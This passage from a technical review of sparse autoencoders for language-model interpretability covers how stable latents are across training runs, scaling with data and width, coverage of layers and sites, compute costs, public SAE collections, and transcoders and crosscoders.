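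### Breaking latents into parts

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that reconstructs the decoder columns of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 columns of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, about four of which are active on each column.

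A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. To test the decompositions, the researchers asked a language model to pick a latent from five options based on descriptions of the latent's parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts' directions were also similar to those of the latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

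The quiz is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are indivisible units. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, large ones are not atomic, and no single width gives a complete set of atomic features. They advise choosing a width to suit the task. They studied only two models, and none of their dictionaries were as wide as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

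Some of the combinations may be avoidable. The "capital E" part of the Einstein latent looks like absorption, which gets worse when few latents can fire at once. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents per token (L0) stayed between 35 and 44 while width grew 128-fold.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They increased $K$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries got wider. About 70% of the decoder columns in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider one, so extra width mostly added to what the narrower dictionaries had found.

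General latents lost to splitting could also return. This table follows the latent for words starting with "a" and gives the share of words with each opening on which it fires:

| Width | K | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries the same $K$ as the widest, the dip in the middle disappeared. So a low $K$ seems to have caused the loss, and width alone might not have fixed it. These results weaken the claim that wide dictionaries must consist of combinations, but activations inside a language model may behave differently from embeddings.

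### Matching latents across training runs

If each training run finds different features of the model, several runs together could find more than a single run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much runs differ. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights.

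Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run need not correspond to latent 5 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder columns. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

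Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained from different starting points on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,072 latents shared 30%. The SAE loss has many local optima, and different starting points can lead to different ones. The Llama figure was probably especially low because the dictionaries were wide and used TopK. In tests on smaller models, wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and TopK dictionaries shared fewer than ReLU ones even at a similar L0. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, but those dictionaries were mostly narrower and used an L1 penalty, and only the latents' decoder columns had to match.

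Extra training runs found new latents but did not find all of them. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that other runs find.

### Subspaces that recur

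Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated the chance that another run contains a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These dictionaries agreed more across runs than Paulo and Belrose's did, perhaps partly because the encoder rows didn't have to match.

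The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Their descriptions more often concerned spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Switching off a group of unstable latents hurt reconstruction and prediction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable latents.

Unstable latents could be noise, or different ways of describing the same thing. For example, if a quantity can point anywhere in a plane, one run might learn three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with two active latents. But the closest latents in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match even though both runs found the same plane.

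Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted for most of the unstable latents in another. They also built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

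The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the toy example because the shared region is large. Its effective rank is about 60–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two runs could share a region that large and still differ a great deal within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

In many models, a dominant direction makes the most important latents unstable between training runs, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement between runs. After Delisle and Tan removed it, only 44–68% of all latents recurred in a second run.

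Repeated runs can still help make a dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. It scored slightly higher on probing and interpretability, and slightly lower on two tests of concept removal. This method does not make the dictionary more complete, because it leaves out the rarer latents that could have filled gaps.

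### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models.

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and usually very close by 25 million. Accuracy at detecting a concept with a single latent changed little with more data. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption or improve interpretability scores, and dictionaries trained on less data often did better on both.

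Individual latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues applied Paulo and Belrose's strict test to Gemma 2 2B, comparing each dictionary with its 500-million-token reference:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reference is another trained dictionary, so a match doesn't prove that a latent corresponds to a real feature. The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the runs did share starting weights, that may explain some of the agreement, and dictionaries trained from different seeds might agree less.

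Five million tokens may be too little text to find rare features, despite the good scores at that size. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, like Lewisham in the earlier example, would probably not appear in the sample.

The choice of training activations also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as far as possible from those already chosen. The second method gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. It favours unusually long activation vectors, so it changes what the dictionary learns as well as how varied its training examples are.

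Training on far more data doesn't remove the disagreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

### A larger pool of features, or no single dictionary?

These results could mean that the model has a large pool of real features and each run finds some of them, or that many dictionaries describe the activations about equally well and none is the correct one.

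The simplest version of the pool theory, in which every run picks its latents at random from a pool of equally likely features, is wrong. Two runs on Pythia shared 42% of their latents, so under this theory each latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from any other run, and a chance of $0.58^8$, or about 1%, of being absent from all eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of latents were absent from all eight.

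A pool with common and rare features fits much better. Nearly every run would find the common ones, but would have too few latents left for all the rare ones. Learning any one rare feature reduces the loss by a similar, tiny amount, so which ones a run learns could depend on chance. This agrees with the low firing rates of unstable latents in GPT-2. However, Paulo and Belrose found that a fair number of their unmatched latents fired more often than the fully shared ones, and rarity can't explain why those latents were unmatched.

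The effect of width also supports the pool explanation, at least for part of the dictionary. On layer 7 of GPT-2, 45% of latents almost always recurred across runs at a width of 16,384, and 43% did at 65,536, so the number of reproducible latents rose from about 7,300 to 28,000. If runs were mostly choosing between equally good descriptions, we would have little reason to expect them to agree on so many more latents.

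A control experiment supports the view that stable latents reflect the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Peng and colleagues add evidence from dictionaries trained on five different selections of text. These dictionaries shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components mostly shared close to none.

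The second interpretation has more support for the unstable remainder. The model's circles for days and months have no natural set of separate directions, so different runs can divide them up differently. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, also found that adding a compatible adjective, as in "yellow shovel", switches off some of the latents that fire on the noun alone. This does not fit well with the view that latents simply list the properties present, although the adjective may also change how the model represents the noun.

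Comparing directions can exaggerate the disagreement. Peng and colleagues point out that if a child feature $c$ occurs only with its parent $p$, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

where $z$ is a feature's strength and $a$ its direction. Both sides give the same activation, and both latents fire on exactly the same inputs, but the child's direction is different. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are at right angles and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the two versions of the child's direction have a cosine similarity of 0.55, so the usual test would call them different latents. A better test would also compare when the latents fire.

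### When a dictionary is provably recoverable

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data end up with the same directions if four conditions hold. The runs must minimise the same loss, their samples must represent the same distribution of activations, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must have the same directions. More data directly addresses only the second.

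Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which the fourth approximately holds. Reconstruction error must be low on practically every activation, and latents must occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths, so that no two always appear together. The directions that are active together must also be nearly at right angles. More precisely, let $D$ be the matrix of decoder columns and $z$ any set of values on the latents active in either of two activations. Then

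$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

must hold for a small $\delta$. If two latents have a value of 1 and their columns are at right angles, $\|z\|^2$ and $\|Dz\|^2$ are both 2. If the columns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, $\|Dz\|^2$ is 3, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.5.

When the conditions hold, two runs learn nearly the same columns and assign nearly the same latent values, apart from differences in order and sign. Stable columns alone don't guarantee stable latent values. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

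On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues' full method achieved an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs. On Pythia-160M, their four versions reached only 0.80–0.87, and the one with the lowest error was the least stable, which they attribute to the difficulty of training it. But even that version, which uses the repeated encoder described earlier, reconstructed real activations far less accurately than artificial ones, so the real data didn't clearly meet the first condition.

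These conditions guarantee that runs agree, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they find the model's own features. Peng and colleagues prove a result of the second kind. They assume that activations are exact sparse sums of real features and that the SAE uses the right $K$ and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. A dictionary with $m$ latents then recovers every feature $i$ whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

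$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where features are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. In other words, a feature must be common compared with all the features beyond the first $m$ put together.

The guarantee is weak if feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues suspected. Suppose the model has ten times as many features as the dictionary has latents. The features beyond the $m$ most common then occur, in total, about 2.3 times as often as the most common feature. Unless $C$ is well below 1, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE will recover even the most common feature. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

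Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams. A strong test would be to train several runs at each width, raise $K$ along with width, and track the latents that only one narrow run finds. If these latents belong to a pool of real features, they should appear in every run once the dictionaries are wide enough, whereas if they are arbitrary choices, they should still appear in only some of the wide runs.

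## Why does each autoencoder cover only one place in the model?

The loss that trains an SAE contains only the activations at one site, their reconstructions and a sparsity penalty. If two models produced identical activations after layer 12 but computed and used them differently, the same training run would give both the same dictionary. A dictionary can therefore show that a feature is present at its site, but not which earlier layers produced it or whether later layers use it.

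Answering those questions requires further experiments. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model. To test for a function, they fixed one latent at a chosen value, left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers. In one case, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had. When they fixed a latent for internal conflict at twice its usual maximum, the model instead gave the word and wrote that it couldn't forget it. This shows that later layers respond to the latent's direction, but not how earlier layers computed it.

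### What each site can show

In symbols, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ is its MLP output. A dictionary for $x_\ell$ shows what information is available to the next layer, but not which block supplied it. A dictionary for $a_k$ or $m_k$ shows only what that one block added.

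Suppose the MLP in layer 3 detects the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and adds a direction for the bridge, and attention in layer 10 copies that direction to the word "it" in the next sentence. Good residual-stream dictionaries from layer 3 onwards would have a bridge latent active on the phrase for as long as the direction stays there. Among the MLP dictionaries, only the one for layer 3 would have a bridge latent active. The attention dictionary for layer 10 would have one active on the word "it".

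Lieberum and colleagues found a difference between sites that is consistent with this. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error starts near zero on the first tokens of a text and rises quickly at all three sites. It keeps rising for attention outputs, though very little after 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. The researchers speculate that attention does more when there is plenty of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local work such as recognising short phrases.

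"Attention output" means different things in different collections of autoencoders. Gemma Scope uses the outputs of the attention heads before the final matrix maps them into the residual stream. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention layer's output, after that matrix has been applied. The matrix is the main source of the low effective rank associated with dead latents, so results from the two sites aren't directly comparable.

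Researchers also disagree about which site is easiest to reconstruct. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B generally beat the others on L0, explained variance and splice loss. But in the Gemma models, splice loss was consistently highest in the residual stream. *Llama Scope* calculates explained variance differently, dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of by its variance, so a dictionary gets credit for reproducing the average activation. If the average makes up half of the squared length, a reconstruction that always outputs the average scores 50% on this measure and 0% on the usual one. This difference can't explain the disagreement over splice loss, which may come from differences between the models, the SAE designs or the exact sites.

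### Why Anthropic chose one middle layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because training and running an SAE there takes less compute. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP's internal layer of neurons, which Anthropic's earlier work had used. The team also expected the middle layer to contain interesting, abstract features.

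The latents they found fit that expectation. One fires on many kinds of transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some also respond to images of it, although the researchers trained the SAEs only on text. But they trained SAEs at only one layer, so they couldn't tell whether another layer would have been better. For GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers chose a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model.

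The third reason was a problem that Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers.

### Features spread over several layers

Training adjusts all of a model's layers together to improve its predictions. The prediction loss often doesn't depend on which layer computes a feature, or on whether a single layer computes all of it. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this matters even in fairly small models, and ask whether it makes any difference in GPT-2 if a feature is in the 17th MLP layer or the 18th.

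Suppose the MLPs in layers 10, 11 and 12 all add to the same feature direction, with strengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. By the earlier $p \cdot a^2$ argument, the benefit of a latent for this feature depends on the square of its strength at the site:

| Site | Strength of the feature | Benefit of a latent, compared with full strength |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 10 | 0.3 | 9% |
| MLP output, layer 11 | 0.3 | 9% |
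| MLP output, layer 12 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Residual stream after layer 10 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Residual stream after layer 11 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Residual stream after layer 12 | 1.0 | 100% |

All three MLP dictionaries might leave the feature out because it contributes little at each site. If they did include it, a researcher would find a weak latent in each, with nothing to show that the three belong together. The residual stream after layer 12 contains the whole feature, because the three contributions add up there.

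The residual stream only partly solves the problem because it contains only what earlier layers have written. A dictionary after layer 11 would find the feature at 0.6 of its final strength. Alternatively, layer 10 might write the feature in some contexts and layer 12 in the rest. A latent after layer 11 would then seem to have unexplained gaps, even if it matched the activations there perfectly. Templeton and colleagues conclude that features partly represented in later layers will remain impossible to interpret properly, and consider the problem fundamental.

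Moving the dictionary to the end of the model would include all the contributions, but the activations there mainly serve to predict the next token. Those activations could lack a feature that the model used earlier and then overwrote.

The evidence for cross-layer superposition in these studies is mostly indirect. He, Shu and colleagues suggest it as the reason their residual-stream dictionaries did best, since a single block may supply only a small fraction of some features, and these fragments could act as noise in training. The Gemma results don't support this conjecture, because FVU there was about the same at all three sites. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also say in *Gemma Scope 2* that separate dictionaries for each layer can give an incomplete picture because of cross-layer superposition. None of the three groups measured how many features are spread across layers.

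### What full coverage would cost

Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer of a model would take much more compute than training the model. Gemma 2 2B is small enough that we can use it to check whether the estimate is plausible.

An SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every pairing of a latent with an input dimension, so a dictionary of width $M$ for activations with $n$ entries has about $2nM$ weights. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with three sites each, or 78 sites. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and for simplicity the calculation treats every site as equally wide. With 16,384 latents at each site, the total is

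$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \times 78 \approx 5.9 \text{ billion weights}$$

The model has about 2.6 billion.

| Width | Weights in one dictionary | Weights at all 78 sites | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 5.9 billion | 2.3 times |
| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 377 billion | 145 times |

With about a million latents, a single dictionary has nearly twice as many weights as the whole model.

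Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and SAEs need far fewer tokens than language models do. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on about 2 trillion tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion and their widest on 16 billion. On those figures, a full set of the narrowest SAEs would take about 0.5% of the compute used to train the model, and a full set with a million latents each would take about 1.2 times the model's training compute. Software that skips inactive latents could reduce these amounts, while training SAEs at several sparsity levels would multiply them.

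Even the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary probably missed many features at its one layer, so a million latents per site would probably miss many too. If the number of training tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, a dictionary with ten times as many latents takes a hundred times the compute to train. The estimate therefore looks reasonable even for a small model. Templeton and colleagues call such compute requirements untenable and say the field needs much more efficient algorithms.

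Activations also take up a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues saved them to disk so that they could train many dictionaries on the same data. For one site in Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations of 3,584 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes and used more than a fifth of the compute that it took to train GPT-3. It produced over 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different L0 values.

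### What the public collections cover

Several groups have released dictionaries for many sites at once. Besides *Llama Scope* and the two Gemma collections, there are two from 2026 for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a collection for three chat-trained models, called Qwen3-Instruct SAE. In the table, "three sites" means the residual stream, MLP output and attention output, and widths are in thousands (K) or millions (M) of latents:

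| Collection | Model | At every layer | At some layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K and 65K, three sites | 1M, residual stream, 3 of 26 layers |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16K and 131K, three sites | 1M, residual stream, 3 of 42 layers |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | None | 131K, residual stream, 3 of 46 layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 33K and 131K, three sites | None |
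| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16K and 262K, three sites | 1M, residual stream, 4 layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 33K to 131K, residual stream | None |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Three sites (16K and 65K for the 1.7B model) | None |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 8B | None | Residual stream, first 9 of 36 layers |

None of these collections has million-latent dictionaries at every layer, and none has one at any attention or MLP output. The even wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each cover a single layer.

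This limits which features researchers can find at most layers. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma 2 2B and few latents are dead, a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens would have an even chance of having a latent at the three layers with the widest dictionaries. At the other 23 layers, a concept would need to occur about once in 65,000 tokens for the same chance.

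Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends using the dictionaries for just four layers, those 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, unless a researcher wants to trace a complete circuit. The dictionaries for these four layers come in more widths and L0 values than those for the other layers.

A dictionary's design can exclude some kinds of activity even at the site it covers. McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fire often, and found that a strong penalty could eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. If such latents usually represent real signals that are active on many tokens, as Sun and colleagues argue, a dictionary without them must either leave those signals in the reconstruction error or divide them among latents that fire less often.

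*Qwen-Scope* discarded activations with extreme lengths to keep training stable. In Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, these are most common on the first token of a text. When Delisle and Tan tested one of the dictionaries for layer 7 of Qwen3 8B on all activations, its FVU was 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average. The dictionary was never trained on the few activations that dominate this score, so the score is a poor measure of how well it describes ordinary tokens.

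### Differences in quality between layers

Reconstruction quality changes smoothly from one layer to the next in Gemma 2, but it changed less regularly in Qwen3 1.7B, where He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries for all 28 layers. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, replacing activations with reconstructions did little harm to predictions in layers 0 and 1, much more in layers 2–4, and then gradually less in the deeper layers.

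He, Wang and colleagues suggest that layers 2–4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily. They see the similar dip at two sites as a sign that it comes from the model. But they used the same training settings throughout, so the dip could also come from settings that suited those layers badly.

Wider dictionaries didn't always perform better. Those with 65,000 latents explained unusually little variance at the attention output of layer 2, and across the attention outputs they preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000. The researchers attribute this to feature splitting and absorption, but dead latents are another possible cause.

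The ranking of sites can also depend on the measure. In Qwen3 4B, dictionaries for MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less variance than those at the other two sites, but MLP dictionaries generally preserved the model's predictions better than attention dictionaries. A researcher who compared sites only by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) could misjudge where reconstruction errors most affect the model's predictions.

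He, Shu and colleagues took residual-stream dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the chat version. The dictionaries worked about as well as they had on the base model at every layer except the last, which is often an exception.

### Sharing a dictionary among similar layers

Each block usually changes the residual stream only a little, so activations in neighbouring layers are similar and their dictionaries overlap. When McDougall and colleagues tried to combine latents from several layers' dictionaries, they found many that represented more or less the same concept. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, use this similarity to save compute by training one SAE for several layers:

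1. Measure the average angle between the residual-stream activations of each pair of layers, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions).
2. Start with each layer in its own group, and repeatedly merge the two groups whose most dissimilar layers are closest.
3. For each possible number of groups, take the largest distance within each group and average these over all groups.
4. Choose the smallest number of groups for which this average is below 0.2, or 36 degrees.
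5. Train one SAE per group, drawing each activation from a random layer in the group.

For example, if the largest distances within three groups are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24, the average is 0.18, which is below the limit of 0.2, so the grouping is acceptable. The researchers chose this limit because reconstruction got worse faster beyond it. They left out the last layer, whose errors followed a different pattern, and gave it its own SAE.

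In tests on three Pythia models with 12, 24 and 16 layers, the method needed 6, 9 and 6 groups of layers. It saved 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7% of the compute for collecting activations and training SAEs, but the fraction of variance left unexplained rose by about 0.015 and the damage to predictions by about 0.6 percentage points. Using a single SAE for all the layers saved the most compute but gave the worst results.

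With the same compute, a researcher could instead train a narrower dictionary for each layer or group the layers evenly. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Method | Variance unexplained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers grouped by similarity | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| Evenly sized groups | 18.9% | 6.6% |
| Narrower dictionary for each layer | 18.8% | 8.1% |

Grouping by similarity was also best on the other two models, except that evenly sized groups harmed predictions less on Pythia-160M. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for separate dictionaries, based on a sample of 64 latents from each.

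Sharing a dictionary across layers could make it harder to find features specific to one layer. A feature present in only one of three grouped layers appears in a third as many training activations as a feature present in all three, so its latent removes only a third as much error. Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents in shared dictionaries typically peak at one layer but remain active in its neighbours, which suggests that many features persist across layers. They didn't measure how many layer-specific features the shared dictionaries lost.

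Halving the resources needed also helps little when the shortfall may be several orders of magnitude. For Gemma 2 2B, half of 377 billion weights is still more than 70 times the size of the model. A shared SAE still processes one layer's activation at a time, so it can't put together a feature whose parts are in different layers, which crosscoders and other cross-layer methods aim to do.

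## Can methods that span several layers close the gaps?

Researchers have developed three kinds of sparse dictionary that do more than describe one activation at one site. They keep an SAE's encoder, decoder and sparsity constraint but change what the dictionary reads and what it has to predict:

| Design | Reads | Predicts | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Input of one MLP | Output of that MLP | An SAE doesn't show how the model computed a feature |
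| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations | Separate SAEs find a feature again in each layer, or miss it because each layer holds only a part |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Residual stream at one layer | Outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones | Both of the above |

### Transcoders

To find out with SAEs whether a latent in layer 3 helps activate one in layer 8, a researcher has to trace its effect through MLPs with thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE latent is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing through them produces either an unmanageably large circuit or one that doesn't separate what holds for a single input from what holds in general.

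A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider one in which few units are active. It uses an SAE's equations, but $x$ is now the MLP's input and the decoder predicts the MLP's output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$, with the usual pressure for sparsity.

Let latent $s$ in layer 3 have value $a_s$ and decoder column $d_s$, and let latent $t$ in layer 8 have encoder row $w_t$. The residual stream carries what $s$ writes straight to layer 8, so $s$ adds $a_s\,(d_s \cdot w_t)$ to the pre-activation of $t$. If $a_s$ is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 2. (The model also rescales the residual stream before each MLP, and researchers treat that scale as a constant.)

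This ability seems to come with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs of identical design at three depths in both the image and text streams of an image generator. At the same L0, the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly lower in all six comparisons.

For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained some transcoders with an extra term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, which handles the linear part of the MLP's computation. This lowered the error at a given L0, because the latents no longer had to approximate a linear map. But the part computed by $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no latents to interpret, and every transcoder still covers only one layer.

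### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues proposed crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each layer:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell^{\top} x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\, z + b_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and the loss adds up the squared errors at all the layers.

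In the earlier example, the MLPs in layers 10, 11 and 12 wrote the same feature with strengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A latent in a dictionary for one of these outputs could remove at most 0.16 of squared error each time the feature occurred. A single crosscoder latent could remove 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34, which would take three active latents in separate dictionaries. A feature spread over several layers is therefore more likely to get a latent in a crosscoder.

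The same sum of errors across layers puts a feature present at only one layer at a disadvantage, because its latent competes with latents that reduce the error at several layers at once. A crosscoder of limited width could miss some of these single-layer features.

Do crosscoder latents really draw on several layers? Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by setting one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and measuring how much each latent's value changed. If $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in latent $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, its functional coherence is

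$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

A latent that depends on one layer scores 1, and one that depends equally on eight layers scores 8. A latent scores 2 if removing one layer changes it by 100%, removing either of two others changes it by 50%, and removing any of the rest has no effect.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. On Pythia-410M, the average score for how many layers a latent reads from was about 2. Earlier work had judged latents by the lengths of their decoder columns. Those lengths were spread almost evenly over the layers and gave an average above 7 on the same scale, so a latent can write to all eight layers while reading from about two.

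Their remedy has two parts. The first builds every layer's weights from a small set of shared factors, so that a latent can't learn unrelated directions in different layers. The second hides each layer from the encoder at random 5% of the time and still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden. Using both parts roughly doubled functional coherence, whereas the shared factors alone barely changed it.

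These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. The probing column gives the average F1 on six classification tasks, and the last column counts the latents that a language model judged to represent a concept rather than a surface pattern such as digits or punctuation:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing F1 | Latents for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 87.0% | 64.8 | Not reported |
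| Standard crosscoder | 78.1% | 51.2 | 405 |
| Shared factors only | 86.3% | 81.9 | Not reported |
| Shared factors and hidden layers | 86.1% | 73.0 | 3,319 |

The standard crosscoder did worse than the separate SAEs on both reconstruction and probing. The new versions were nearly as good as the SAEs at reconstruction and better at probing, but the version with the best probing score was not the one whose latents draw on more layers. The counts of concepts are rough, since Demou and colleagues warn that the judge was not always reliable on this distinction. They also trained each version only once.

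### Cross-layer transcoders and their price

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

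The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers, together with a sparsity penalty on each latent of

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\, \|w_i\|\, a_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ joins all the decoder columns of latent $i$ end to end. The tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the total penalty is close to a count of active latents.

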